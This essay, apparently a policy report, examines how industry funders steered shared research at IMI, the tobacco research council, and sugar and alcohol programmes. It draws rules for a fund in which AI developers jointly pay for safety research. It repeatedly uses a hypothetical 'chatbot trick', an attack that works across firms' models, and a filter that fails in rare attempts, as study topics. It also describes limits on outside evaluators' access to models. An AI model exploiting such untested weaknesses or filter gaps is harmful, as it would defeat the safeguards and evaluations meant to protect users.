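The matching rule probably gave the companies their greatest power. Both sides had the same veto in a vote, as the Commission pointed out when it told the campaigners that the board could decide nothing without its agreement. But if the Commission wanted research that the companies did not, it could block their topics in return but could not make them pay for its own. In 2019 the board learned that the companies had not committed enough to cover a planned call. EFPIA said it would press the companies' heads of research to say what they could realistically commit, and the board went ahead without knowing how much that would be.

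The campaigners tried to measure the effect by comparing IMI's projects with 25 research priorities that the World Health Organization (WHO) published in 2013. They found 17 projects on Alzheimer's disease, 12 on diabetes and 10 on cancer, but none on seven of the priorities, including newborn health and severe bleeding after childbirth. Drug companies were already investing heavily in cancer and diabetes, so the agenda seems to reflect what the firms expected to sell.

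However, the count is crude, because it came from keyword searches of project summaries and ignored how much money each project received. It gave ischaemic heart disease a zero although IMI listed three projects on cardiovascular disease. Alzheimer's research also had a better claim to public money than the totals suggest, because drug companies had been pulling out of it after repeated failures. IMI replied that its job was to improve the health of European citizens and that another EU programme covered diseases of poverty. EFPIA had earlier defended IMI's priorities as in line with the WHO's, naming cancer, diabetes, osteoarthritis and cardiovascular disease. The WHO's list included most of these, but a funder can agree with a long list and still choose only the items it finds profitable.

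### The dispute over epidemic preparedness

IMI had already struggled with this subject. Its first agenda did not mention Ebola, but neither did the WHO's list. After the 2014 outbreak in West Africa, the Commission asked IMI to make Ebola an urgent priority. One project spent nearly €5 million on a promising vaccine, but the project started in March 2015, after the epidemic had peaked.

By the March 2018 meeting of IMI's governing board, the Commission wanted to make "biopreparedness", meaning readiness for epidemics, a regulatory topic for IMI. Corporate Europe Observatory cites the minutes of that meeting as evidence that the industry side rejected the idea. It says the minutes also record a decision against any immediate joint investment with the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international body that funds vaccine development.

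The campaigners published this in May 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic made it look especially bad. IMI had launched a €45 million emergency call for coronavirus treatments and tests that March, which the campaigners presented as another late response.

EFPIA's *Statement on the Corporate Europe Observatory Report on the Innovative Medicines Initiative* called the criticism biased and a misrepresentation. It listed what more than 100 projects had produced, including 136 validated biomarkers (measurable signs of a disease or of a drug's effect) and eight clinical trial networks. It did not mention the preparedness topic, so it neither denied that the companies had turned it down nor explained why. IMI also wrote to the campaigners, and on July 10 Corporate Europe Observatory posted a new version of its report with a different subtitle for the Ebola section.

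The refusal deserves criticism, but IMI might not have had a coronavirus treatment ready even if the companies had agreed to the topic. A regulatory topic would probably have dealt with how to test and approve products in an emergency, which is useful but different from developing them. The companies may also have thought the new coalition or another EU programme was better suited to the work. Because the board did not publish its minutes, nobody outside could ask the companies for their reasons in 2018, when the answer might have made a difference.

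An AI safety fund could easily repeat this. The Ebola and coronavirus money both came after people had started dying, when the demand for treatments was obvious. Firms have little to gain from research on an attack that nobody has used or a weakness that nobody has reported, and it may bring them bad news. If a fund requires a firm to match the funding for every project, this research will probably wait until after the first serious incident.

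### What the official evaluations found

The EU has to evaluate its research programmes, and the evaluators' criticisms carry more weight than the campaigners' because the evaluators had less reason to look for fault. The 2017 interim evaluation of IMI's second phase, as quoted by Corporate Europe Observatory, called the agenda-setting opaque and "too much top-down industry driven". The evaluators found that the Strategic Governing Groups had a very significant impact on the board's decisions and the choice of topics, while the Scientific Committee and a group representing national governments had no significant influence. The companies defended their large role by pointing out that they provided half the projects' funding.

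The evaluators also found that IMI had operated for almost ten years without performance indicators, although two earlier evaluations had recommended them. Companies often refused to show auditors the timesheets behind their contributions, saying the records would reveal confidential work. As a result, the EU could not easily check whether it was matching real costs.

The interim evaluation of the first phase, as the Council of the European Union summarised it in 2014, also found that IMI helped companies, academics and others learn from each other and contributed significantly to more open research. The Council added that no other European programme had brought drug companies together on such a scale. That may be true, and the companies may have joined partly because they controlled the topics. The evaluations can't show how many companies would have stayed away if scientists or officials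 had written the topics.

On a web page that it later removed, EFPIA gave a less flattering explanation of why companies took part, stating that in some cases IMI's projects "replicate work that individual companies would have had to do anyway". In Irwin and Klenow's view, this kind of saving doesn't justify a subsidy.

### What the successor changed

The Innovative Health Initiative replaced IMI in 2021. Its founding regulation provides up to €1.2 billion of EU money, again on condition that private partners match it. EFPIA now shares the private side with three other associations, which represent makers of medical devices, imaging equipment and biotechnology. The EU still holds half the votes, and the private members share the other half.

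The Innovative Health Initiative's *Governing Board Rules and Procedures* (2023) keep the 75% threshold. If the four associations split their half evenly, each has 12.5%, and the Commission needs at least two of them to pass a decision. The Commission's Banzhaf index is then 11/23, or 48%, and each association's is 3/23, or 13%. EFPIA alone could no longer block a decision, but any three associations together could.

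The attendance rules may give some of this power back. A meeting is valid only if every private member sends someone. If one stays away, the chair can put the decision to a written vote, but any board member can cancel the vote by asking to discuss the matter at a meeting. One association could therefore delay a decision by missing the meeting and then asking for another. Members have a duty to attend, and there is no sign that anyone has tried this, but a fund that copies these rules should change them to prevent it.

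The larger change concerns who helps to write the topics. All stakeholders must be able to suggest areas for future calls, and a Science and Innovation Panel has replaced the Scientific Committee. It advises on priorities and on the content of calls, and its permanent members can include:

- two Commission officials
- four industry representatives
- two representatives of national governments
- four scientists, one of whom is the chair
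- up to six others, such as regulators and patients

Industry holds at most a third of the panel's permanent seats if the last group is empty, and 22% if all six of that group's places are filled. That is a big improvement on the old groups, where industry could outnumber others twenty to one. MedTech Europe, the devices association, considers the panel one of the most important changes. But the panel only advises the board, and its industry members, officials and government representatives must all agree before it invites an extra expert.

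The funding rule changed less. Participants must normally contribute at least 45% of a project's eligible costs and the costs of related work. The annual work programme may allow a lower share in exceptional cases, which could let the Commission fund a public health topic that companies find unattractive. But the board approves the work programme, so the companies' associations have to vote for the exception.

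Four years after the reform, small drug developers that depended on the programme still thought they needed the big firms' interest before they could apply. *Breaking barriers to effective funding for innovative medical countermeasures* (2025), published by HERA, the EU's health emergency authority, includes slides in which Marc Gitzinger summarised how small companies working on drug-resistant infections view the programme. He complained that it had too few relevant calls, that consortia were too large, and that a topic needed EFPIA "appetite". Gitzinger runs one such company and leads their alliance, so he was also arguing for money.

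### Nominations at the Structural Genomics Consortium

The Structural Genomics Consortium lets its funders choose topics without letting any one of them veto the others' choices. The consortium is a charity that works out the three-dimensional shapes of human proteins, which helps scientists design drugs. Its funders include governments, charities, and drug companies such as Bayer, Boehringer Ingelheim and Genentech, according to its *FAQ for Non-Scientists*. IMI also helped fund it.

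*Open Science in Cross-Sector Partnerships*, from UIDP, an American organisation that promotes cooperation between universities and companies, lists what members of the Structural Genomics Consortium get for their money. They can nominate proteins for study, work on joint projects, propose people for the board and committees, and send scientists to work in the laboratories. They get no private results. Under its *Open Science Policy*, the consortium releases its outputs into the public domain.

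The consortium combines the funders' nominations into a confidential list. Perkmann and Schildt (2015) call this "mediated revealing" in *Open data partnerships between firms and universities*, their study of the consortium. A company can get the structure of a protein that matters to it without its rivals knowing who nominated the protein, even though everyone eventually sees the structure.

Aled Edwards, chief executive of the Structural Genomics Consortium, told SciBX, a biotechnology publication, that the consortium began in 2003 with two people, empty laboratories and $100 million. It had to solve 350 protein structures by mid-2007 from a list that the funders provided, and it solved 465. The goal for the next phase was 650, and by 2011 it had solved 692. Funders can therefore control the list without slowing the work, although these totals don't measure whether the proteins were the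 most important ones. In a 2010 presentation, the consortium advised others to set measurable goals and not to run projects "by committee" or by consensus.

Under a nomination system, a topic needs only one firm's support, so unusual ideas are much more likely to be selected than under majority voting. If each of four firms independently wants a topic with probability 0.2, at least one will want it 59% of the time, at least three (a majority) 2.7% of the time, and all four about once in 600 cases.

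Confidential nominations could help an AI fund even more than a drug fund. A developer that had found the chatbot trick in its own model could nominate the study without admitting the problem. If the test covered all five firms' models, nobody could tell which firm had asked for it. Each firm would also have less reason to stay quiet, knowing that a rival might nominate the subject anyway.

The comparison is limited because a protein's shape almost never embarrasses a drug company, so the consortium's funders have little reason to keep a protein off the list. But if all five AI developers would prefer that nobody study the trick, none of them will nominate it. If the list is confidential, outsiders also can't see or criticise what is missing.

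The Structural Genomics Consortium has partly solved this by also taking suggestions from outside scientists. For a programme that produced research tools for disease-linked proteins, it published its criteria, which included strong evidence of a link to a disease and a need for tools. The University of Oxford handled the suggestions and reserved the right to publish the list of nominated genes, according to terms on another page of the consortium's website. Funders could therefore keep their interests private while the public could find out what outsiders had asked for.

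The funders also keep control at board level. According to the Structural Genomics Consortium's *Governance* page, the board consists of representatives of the major funders, while scientific committees direct the research. If most funders were unhappy, they could still change the whole programme, but one funder alone would find it hard to keep a protein off the list.

### Voting rules for a shared AI fund

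For five AI developers, equal votes are better than votes in proportion to funding, which could leave the smaller firms paying for no influence. If the largest funders insist on more, they could have extra votes on the budget but not on research topics.

The board should include independent members and vote to block topics rather than to approve them. For example, each firm could nominate several topics a year in confidence, and outside researchers could nominate others in public. Every eligible nomination would go on to scientific review unless six of nine board members voted against it. With five company members and four independent ones, the firms could block the chatbot study only by persuading at least one independent member to vote with them. The board should publish each refusal and its reasons, since the preparedness dispute surfaced two years late partly because IMI's minutes were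 secret.

These rules have little effect if the firms commit money project by project. IMI's companies could have lost every vote and still decided what happened by declining to contribute. Each firm should pay its share in cash before nominations open. Any computing time it gives should be on top of that share and should not affect votes or the amount of public money.

Some firms may refuse to join a fund in which they have no veto. The founders could offer them a weaker right, to keep their own money out of a particular study. Funders of the Alignment Project appear to have something similar. In the four-firm fund, if W declined to support a $2 million study, X, Y and Z could split the bill in proportion to their shares, paying $1 million, about $670,000 and about $330,000. If all four declined, only public or charitable money could pay for the study. The founders should grant this right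 only if part of the budget comes from outside the firms, and they should limit how often a firm can use it. Otherwise the right will become a veto.

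## Choosing the projects

Once a fund has agreed on its topics, funders who don't want to seem biased usually appoint a scientific advisory board of outside experts to evaluate proposals. The fund publishes a call for proposals, the experts score the submissions, and the fund pays for projects in order of score until the money runs out. The Alignment Project used a longer version of this procedure.

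An advisory board can rank only the proposals that reach it. Suppose the five AI developers' fund has $10 million for projects that cost $1 million each. It receives forty proposals, and the board ranks the chatbot study seventh. The study should get its money, but the firms could prevent that without ever overruling the board:

- They could spend $4 million on projects of their own choosing, leaving the board enough for only six.
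- They could write the call to cover defences but not attacks, so that the board never saw the study.
- They could talk to staff and favoured researchers beforehand, so that the call described a project someone had already planned.

Companies that sell cigarettes, sugar and alcohol have tried all of these.

### The cigarette makers' second channel

In 1954, as evidence grew that smoking caused lung cancer, the heads of the biggest American tobacco companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee with John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill persuaded them that they should support science rather than shun it, and that they could use it to sow doubt. The companies promised in newspaper advertisements to pay for impartial research on smoking and to publish the results. In 1964 they renamed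 the committee the Council for Tobacco Research.

The council assured the public that its Scientific Advisory Board selected independent scientists, who then worked in complete freedom. Its last scientific director, the biochemist Harmon McAllister, described the procedure in his court testimony, *Joint Defendants' Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D.* Board members rated each application and advised the scientific director, who had the final say on which projects to fund and for how much, although McAllister had never worked for a tobacco company.

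The advisory board mostly supported ordinary science. Tobacco companies were a large and growing source of money for basic biomedical research, according to *Science*'s *Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate* (1996). The US government sued the companies in 1999, and in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (2006), the federal judge Gladys Kessler found that the council's grants went largely to work on the basic processes of disease, which had little bearing on what cigarettes did to people. Such research may eventually help to explain cancer, but it was unlikely to embarrass a cigarette maker. The council neglected the direct questions of whether smoking caused the illnesses doctors saw in smokers and how dangerous it was.

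Besides its grants, the council funded research through "special projects" that never went before the advisory board. The general counsels (chief lawyers) of six cigarette makers directed them with the help of outside law firms. Kessler found that the projects were mainly meant to develop friendly witnesses for lawsuits, Congress and regulators. SourceWatch's *CTR Special Projects*, a page on a wiki about corporate influence, reproduces her findings on what each company paid between 1966 and October 1990.

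| Company | Payments to special projects | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| R.J. Reynolds | $6.03 million | 33% |
| Philip Morris | $5.84 million | 32% |
| Brown & Williamson | $2.57 million | 14% |
| Lorillard | $1.64 million | 9% |
| Liggett | $0.14 million | 1% |
| American Tobacco | $0.03 million | 0.2% |
| Not attributed to a company | $2.02 million | 11% |
| Total | $18.27 million | 100% |

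Reynolds and Philip Morris provided almost two thirds of the money. American Tobacco paid less than $30,000 over nearly 25 years, yet its chief lawyer helped to oversee the projects. Evidently, the companies that paid most were not the only ones with influence over the projects.

The lawyers' influence extended beyond the special projects. In January 1966 a lawyer told the president of Lorillard that the industry's lawyers and the council's staff were reviewing the whole research programme to develop a "master plan". He divided research into three categories: adversary needs, such as lawsuits and hearings in Congress; defensive needs; and basic research. The companies would pay for some projects through the council and for others through accounts that law firms managed.

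The lawyers tried to keep the law firms' accounts out of the written record. At a meeting in January 1978 they were told not to discuss the details of one account in writing and to telephone with any questions. If a company's lawyer had not answered a letter by a given date, the others would take that as agreement. A company could therefore approve a project without anyone recording its approval.

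The companies then used the results without saying where the money had come from. Kessler found that the Tobacco Institute, their trade association, presented scientists as independent without disclosing that they had been paid through special projects or the lawyers' accounts. According to the Los Angeles Times (1994), opponents of a smoking-control measure on California's 1980 ballot did much the same when they quoted scientists who played down second-hand smoke. Hong and Bero (2002) report that the companies wanted a study to refute Japanese evidence linking second-hand smoke to lung cancer. The companies considered paying for it through the Center for Indoor Air Research, another jointly funded body, to hide their involvement.

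Bero and colleagues (1995), in *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program*, had already examined the lawyers' role through papers from Brown & Williamson and its parent, British American Tobacco. They concluded that scientific merit had played little part in the choice of these projects, despite what the industry told the public. Many of the papers came from an anonymous source, who may have picked the most damaging ones. But Kessler reached a similar conclusion eleven years later, after the government had obtained documents from all the main companies and the companies had been able to reply.

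### The companies' defence

The companies argued that the council had been independent. As part of their case, McAllister testified about the board's reviews, the members who came from the National Cancer Institute, the Surgeon General's citations of research the council had funded, and publications by its grantees that linked smoking to disease. Carl Seltzer, a scientist who received money for special projects, told the Los Angeles Times that the council had supported all kinds of research, including some "contrary to the interests of the tobacco companies".

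Much of this defence may be true. In 1998 the Minnesota Daily reported that the council's critics described two boards, an independent one for basic science and an informal one that industry lawyers controlled. The defence is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks the council's grants were a sham, but it doesn't explain why the lawyers' projects bypassed the advisory board, or why a body that promised to investigate smoking spent so much on other subjects. The legitimate grants probably made the special projects more useful, since both went out under the council's name.

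Some accusations against the council go further than the evidence. Sarokin (1992), the judge in a smoker's lawsuit, *Haines v. Liggett Group, Inc.*, wrote a scathing opinion that drew on the smoker's evidence. According to that evidence, the companies had diverted research likely to implicate smoking into special projects, where legal privilege could keep it secret. Later that year, an appeals court reversed his order to release the documents, so his opinion is a weak basis for the claim.

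Kessler's findings are more reliable because they followed a full trial, and she upheld most, but not all, of the government's fraud allegations. An appeals court affirmed her judgment in part in 2009, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010. Before the trial, the companies had agreed in a 1998 settlement with American states to dissolve the council, and Kessler barred them from recreating it.

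### Writing the call to leave out the question

Funders can also influence a call that somebody else publishes. In 1971 the US National Institute of Dental Research launched a publicly funded programme to reduce tooth decay. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, a study of the industry's internal documents, found that sugar companies had taken part in the planning. The institute put 78% of the industry's submission into its call for research applications. The programme concentrated on reducing the harm that sugar does to teeth, which suited the companies far better than research on eating less sugar. As with Google DeepMind's multi-agent call, the companies influenced the programme before reviewers saw any applications.

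Officials can have good reasons to consult an industry. The National Cancer Institute invited tobacco companies to help plan its work on a less dangerous cigarette because they knew the product and would have to make any new version. An AI fund needs the developers' advice for similar reasons. A researcher who designs a defence against the chatbot trick without asking how the firms run their models may produce something the firms cannot use. But the firms should give that advice in writing, and the advisory board should have the final say on the wording of the call. The call should also list any closely related questions it excludes, with reasons. If it included the line "This call covers defences only", the chatbot researcher and any interested journalist would at least know that someone had decided to leave attacks out.

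### The drinks companies' trial

In the Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health trial, the funders had influence before there was a call for proposals. Some observational studies had found less heart disease and diabetes among moderate drinkers, but people who choose to drink moderately may be healthier for other reasons. The trial was supposed to settle the question by randomly assigning about 7,800 people, all at least 50 and at high risk of heart disease, to have one drink a day or abstain. Researchers would follow them for an average of six years.

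The National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism, part of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), expected to spend $20 million on the trial over ten years. Five rival drinks companies (Anheuser-Busch InBev, Carlsberg, Diageo, Heineken and Pernod Ricard) were to contribute another $67.7 million, or 77% of the money promised. They gave through the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health, a separate nonprofit, which should have kept them at a distance from the researchers.

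The NIH's inquiry found that the foundation had done its job properly, but officials at the alcohol institute had broken the rules before the foundation became involved. They had been in frequent contact with the industry since 2013, although NIH policy prohibits staff from soliciting gifts. According to *$100m alcohol study is cancelled amid pro-industry “bias”* (2018), they told executives that the trial could provide the evidence needed to recommend alcohol as part of a healthy diet. Investigators concluded that some of these contacts appeared to be deliberate attempts to frame the research around a benefit.

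The early contacts also gave one researcher a head start. The NIH is supposed to award money competitively, but Medical Brief reported that the inquiry found discussions between NIH staff and Kenneth Mukamal, who went on to lead the trial, had "effectively steered funding" to him. A rival could still have applied when the call came out, but would have been competing with someone who had already discussed the project with the funder.

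### A design that could miss the harm

The NIH's investigators also criticised the design because the trial had too few participants and followed them too briefly, so it "could show benefits while missing harms". Heart attacks are common among older people at high risk, but the cancers that alcohol can cause are rarer and take longer to appear.

Suppose, for illustration, that 18% of the abstainers would have a heart attack or stroke within six years, and that a daily drink cut that rate by 15%. With 3,900 people in each group, the trial would have about a 90% chance of detecting the benefit at the usual 5% significance level. Suppose also that 2% of abstainers would develop a type of cancer that alcohol can cause, and that the drink raised that rate by 15%. The trial would have only about a 15% chance of detecting this harm. An 80% chance would require about 73,000 participants in total.

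Nobody was going to pay for a trial large enough to detect the harms of drinking, so the small sample doesn't prove bias. But a trial that could not detect those harms could not show that drinking was good for people overall, which is roughly the result officials had led the executives to expect.

AI safety tests can have the same weakness. Suppose a fund pays for a test of a filter that stops the common version of the chatbot trick but fails once in every 2,000 attempts. If the researchers make 500 attempts, they have a 78% chance of seeing no failures. That result would be accurate, but it would be little evidence that the filter can stop a user who keeps trying. An advisory board should therefore check which failures a proposed study could detect, and ask for a larger study if it would miss the most important ones.

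### How the trial ended

The trial began enrolling people on February 5, 2018. On March 17 The New York Times reported that scientists and officials had sought money from the drinks companies. The NIH announced an investigation within days, suspended the trial on May 10 and decided in June to end it. By then the trial had enrolled 105 people and spent $4 million of public money and $11.8 million from the companies. George Koob, who ran the alcohol institute, considered the trial "irrevocably damaged", according to MPR News' *NIH cancels study of possible alcohol effects* (2018).

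Ending the trial left a good question open. The National Academies later reviewed the evidence on moderate drinking, reached no conclusion with high certainty, and thought one was unlikely without a randomised trial. In 2026 researchers were describing another large trial, which compares giving up alcohol with drinking moderately. The public institute had offered less than a quarter of the money for the first trial, so it might never have started without the companies. The companies' money could have been acceptable if they had committed it before anyone discussed the design with them, and if several teams had then competed to do the work.

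### Are AI firms like cigarette makers?

The council's lawyers had so much influence over research partly because the companies feared lawsuits. According to the Minnesota District Court's *Report of Special Master*, smokers had been suing since 1954, and the first case involving the council came in 1964. Any study that linked cigarettes to disease could have become evidence in a later case. The companies could also do little in response to such findings, because the harm came from using cigarettes as intended.

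AI developers are in a different position. They can often fix a weakness once they know about it, and their customers want them to. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have to acknowledge publicly that their models pose risks, so they have less reason to pay for research to deny it. They are probably more like the drinks companies, which wanted evidence that their product was good for people. A developer may favour studies of safeguards that are likely to work, or of what AI can do for medicine, over studies that might find something wrong.

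That could change if people harmed by chatbots began to win large damages. A study showing that a firm knew about the trick for a year before fixing it would then help a plaintiff, and the firm's lawyers would want to see proposals early. Founders should not assume that an AI fund will stay as it is now.

The cigarette makers' record is also unusually complete because lawsuits made well over a million pages of the council's documents public. No court has opened an AI safety fund's files this way, so the lack of similar evidence against AI firms is only mildly reassuring.

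### Rules that would have caught these problems

| Warning sign | Where it appeared | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Some projects skip the advisory board | Council for Tobacco Research | All money goes through one channel, with the same review for every project |
| Lawyers propose or select research | Council for Tobacco Research | Lawyers may advise on legal risk but may not nominate or rank projects |
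| Silence counts as approval | Council for Tobacco Research | Every approval is in writing, with a name and a date |
| The call covers remedies but not the cause | Tooth decay programme | The advisory board approves the call and publishes what it excludes |
| Funders talk to staff or applicants before the call | Alcohol trial | The fund publishes a log of all contacts with funders |

Requiring all money to go through one channel would have exposed the special projects quickly, because the council would have had to send them to its board before paying for them. But the companies could still have used their law firms' accounts, which the council did not control. The rule therefore has to bind the members as well as the fund. Each firm should remain free to study whatever it likes on its own, but two or more members that pay for safety research together outside the fund should disclose it. Members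 should also agree not to describe any project as the fund's work unless the advisory board has reviewed it.

**A published log of contacts** should record who met, when, what they discussed and which documents they exchanged. It has to start with the first approach to a possible funder, because the alcohol officials were talking to the industry about five years before the trial enrolled anyone. People willing to break the rules may leave meetings out, and the alcohol institute's staff were already ignoring a ban on soliciting gifts. But the log makes a breach much easier to prove, because an investigator who finds an email showing an unlogged meeting does not have to work out whether the conversation was improper.

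The log should include the firms' technical advice on the call for applications, but not every routine email about invoices, because few people would read a log that long. Staff could publish it a month after each contact, or sooner if applications are about to close, so that other applicants can see what a rival may have learned.

**Keeping rejected proposals for audit** would show whether staff were removing awkward projects before the board saw them. The fund should keep everything researchers send, including early enquiries and expressions of interest, because staff can discourage an idea before it becomes a full application. Every year or two, an outside scientist with no ties to the members could compare the rejected proposals with the funded ones and publish the findings without revealing anyone's unpublished ideas. The auditor would notice if staff had turned down the chatbot study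 as "out of scope" while funding a similar study of a weakness in only one firm's model.

Researchers who expect a refusal will take their ideas elsewhere, particularly if they hope to get other grants from the same firms, so an audit will miss the proposals they never wrote. The auditor should therefore also interview some researchers who work on the subject but have never applied, and ask them why.

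## Protecting staff, access and publication

The chatbot study may never take place, even if the advisory board ranks it first and the fund awards the money. It needs a researcher, who has an employer now and will want another job later, and it needs the five developers to let that researcher test their models. Both conditions affect the research agenda early, even if the board is perfectly neutral, because researchers seldom propose a study that could annoy a future employer or that needs access they don't expect to get.

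### The Health Effects Institute

In 1980, eleven years after the Justice Department sued them over pollution controls, American carmakers helped to found the Health Effects Institute, a research body that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was also willing to trust. Congress had amended the Clean Air Act in 1977 to make vehicle companies test how their emissions affected health. The companies and the EPA were on poor terms, and the institute's slides describe the research of the time as "dueling, defensive science". The head of the EPA and the companies' chief executives decided that they needed a better way to produce evidence both sides could believe.

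EPA pays about half of the core budget and the vehicle industry pays the rest. GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986) counted 24 car and engine manufacturers among the funders. They divide their half roughly in proportion to their American sales. EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019) puts the agency's grant for 2015 to 2020 at $25 million, or about $5 million a year.

No sponsor's employee sits on the board. The head of EPA and the main industry sponsors have to agree on its members, which gives each side a veto over people but none over topics. The first chairman was Archibald Cox, who had been the special prosecutor in the Watergate scandal. The board then appoints two committees of scientists without asking the sponsors:

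- The Research Committee chooses studies by competition and oversees them.
- The Review Committee judges the finished work and publishes a commentary on it. According to MDWiki's *Health Effects Institute*, it has no part in selecting or overseeing studies.

Keeping the two apart guards against scientists' attachment to projects they have supervised. The Alignment Project similarly kept its research sponsors off its panel.

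The sponsors' main opportunity to influence the agenda is the five-year strategic plan, which the Research Committee and the staff draw up after consulting sponsors and other interested parties. The Health Effects Institute consulted EPA, the companies and outside scientists on its plan for 2020 to 2025. A carmaker could use the consultation to argue for studying dust from tyres before exhaust from engines. But it would be only one of many parties consulted, and it would not have chosen the committee's members.

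This structure probably works largely because the sponsors have opposing interests. EPA needs evidence of harm to justify its rules, while the companies want to know whether an expensive rule is necessary, so each side watches for bias towards the other. Five AI developers who would all prefer not to study a shared flaw could copy the committees exactly and still lack that check. They would need a public funder with an interest in finding the flaw.

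### Reanalysing the studies behind the soot rules

The hardest test of the institute's reputation concerned two studies it had not commissioned. In 1993 a Harvard team reported that the death rate in the dirtiest of six American cities was 26% higher than in the cleanest, after allowing for smoking and other differences. Two years later, researchers using the American Cancer Society's records on more than half a million people found a 17% difference in death rates between the most and least polluted areas. EPA relied heavily on both studies when it set its first limits on fine particles in 1997.

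The limits would be expensive, and industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data. The researchers refused to release it because they had promised participants confidentiality. Harvard and the cancer society instead asked the Health Effects Institute to organise an independent reanalysis, and agreed to open their records to the team it chose.

An expert panel held a competition and chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. A separate panel reviewed the results. The team first checked the data against original questionnaires and death certificates and repeated the published calculations. It found programming errors that had left out some follow-up time in one study and some participants in the other, but correcting them made little difference. The death rate came out 28% higher in the dirtiest city, compared with the original 26%, and 18% higher in the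 most polluted areas, compared with 17%.

The team then tested whether the result held up under other statistical models and after adding factors that the original researchers had left out, such as local income and climate. The link between particles and deaths remained in most of these tests. But it was stronger among people with less education, and in the cancer society's data it weakened considerably after the team allowed for sulphur dioxide, another pollutant. The institute published all of this in July 2000. Its reviewers accepted that the original findings were sound, but cautioned that particles might be a proxy for a mixture of pollutants.

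The reanalysis confirmed the evidence for a rule that many of the companies helping to fund the institute disliked, and it published a complication about sulphur dioxide that EPA had to accept. This is good evidence that the institute's findings did not depend on its sponsors. It is weaker evidence about who controlled the research agenda, because Harvard and the cancer society had already chosen the question and Congress was demanding an answer.

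### Complaints from both sides

The reanalysis did not satisfy opponents of the particle limits, who still could not examine the data themselves. In 2013 the science committee of the House of Representatives subpoenaed EPA for the data behind both studies. In 2017 the epidemiologist James Enstrom published his own analysis of early cancer society records and found no significant link between fine particles and deaths. The researchers behind the earlier work disputed his methods.

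People who want stricter rules have the opposite worry, that a body half funded by engine makers will keep asking for more research. In 1999, a year after California declared diesel soot a toxic air contaminant, an institute panel concluded that studies of railway workers were not suitable for estimating how much lung cancer diesel exhaust causes at ordinary exposures. Engine makers had good reason to welcome that conclusion. In 2015, however, another institute panel judged that newer studies of miners and truck drivers were good enough for such estimates. This change is roughly what one would expect if the panels were following the evidence, although regulators had waited 16 years.

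The institute's energy programme, which studies oil and gas production, is more open to this complaint. HEI Energy's *Sponsors* names ConocoPhillips, ExxonMobil and Halliburton alongside EPA and a charitable foundation. The programme promises to select and review its research independently of them, but readers have to judge that promise without a record as long as the vehicle programme's.

The government's half of the money has also become less certain. In July 2025 EPA announced that it would close its Office of Research and Development, the first EPA office in the list of funders on the Health Effects Institute's *HEI Sponsors* page. A month later, the institute's *Energy Research Program* (2025) still described it as jointly funded by government and industry. The sponsors page says that the institute "typically" receives balanced funding. If EPA's contribution fell from $5 million to $2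 million a year while the companies kept paying $5 million, the companies' share would rise from half to 71% without their asking for it.

### Who employs the researchers

The Health Effects Institute employs permanent staff to manage research and pays university scientists to do it. SEMATECH filled more than half of its technical posts with assignees from its member companies. In another arrangement, used in AI evaluation, a nonprofit's employees work temporarily in a developer's offices.

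| Who does the research | Who pays them | Likely next employer | What they may prefer not to study |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fund's permanent staff | The fund | The fund, or a member firm with higher salaries | Subjects that could make a member stop paying |
| Assignees | The firm that lent them | The same firm | Faults in their own firm's products |
| University scientists with grants | A university | A university or an AI developer | Work that is slow to publish or needs secret access |
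| Evaluators from a nonprofit | Its donors | The nonprofit or an AI developer | Subjects that could cost them their access |

Assignees bring up-to-date knowledge that nobody else has. An engineer from firm B knows how B's safety training works and whom to call when an experiment breaks. But after two years at the fund, she will return to a manager who decides her next promotion. If she suspects that the chatbot trick works especially well on B's model, she can protect herself without hiding anything by suggesting that the team start with something else. The fund could avoid this by assigning her to rivals' models, but those firms would not want B's employee studying their unreleased products.

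Assignees therefore suit work on shared tools better than work on the members' weaknesses. A fund that uses them should write their performance reviews itself and, contrary to SEMATECH's rule, be free to hire any who want to stay. The firms may respond by lending less talented people, but a safety fund should probably accept that.

Tenured university scientists are better protected, but much of the work falls to doctoral students and junior researchers, many of whom hope to work for an AI developer. A thesis also takes several years to finish, and by then the developers will have replaced the models it covers. This delay is less of a problem for the Health Effects Institute because engines change slowly.

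Permanent staff can move faster and build experience over many projects, although AI developers can usually outbid a charity for the best of them. A ban on ever joining a member firm would put off most good applicants. A rule that staff stop working on a firm's models once they start discussing a job there would be easier to accept, particularly if they also had to wait some months before joining. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its rules for outside assessors.

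Most safety funds would do best to have a small permanent staff develop the research questions and to give universities and nonprofits grants for most of the studies. Employees on loan from the firms can explain how the firms' systems work without deciding what anyone studies.

### Why access matters more for AI

Anyone can buy a diesel engine and measure its emissions. Researchers can similarly test the chatbot trick on models already on sale, unless the developer closes their accounts. But without access from the developer, they cannot find out whether the trick works on an unreleased model, or which part of the training failed to prevent it. Some models never go on sale because developers use them only internally.

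Developers have good reasons to be careful, since details of a model's training are valuable to competitors and some could help criminals. Before 2026 they mostly gave outside evaluators limited access, under terms that favoured the developer. METR (2026), an American nonprofit that tests what advanced models can do, described such terms unusually frankly in its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post about the evaluation. Both organisations informally understood that the review covered only confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked METR from publishing any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR advised readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

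### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic promised in September 2026 to let independent evaluators work inside the company. On October 15, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and desks. Boero (2026) adds in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

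Broad access affects the research agenda as well as the quality of the answers. An outsider who must request particular data has to guess in advance what will matter. Someone who can use internal tools and talk to employees can find a better question partway through the project and pursue it.

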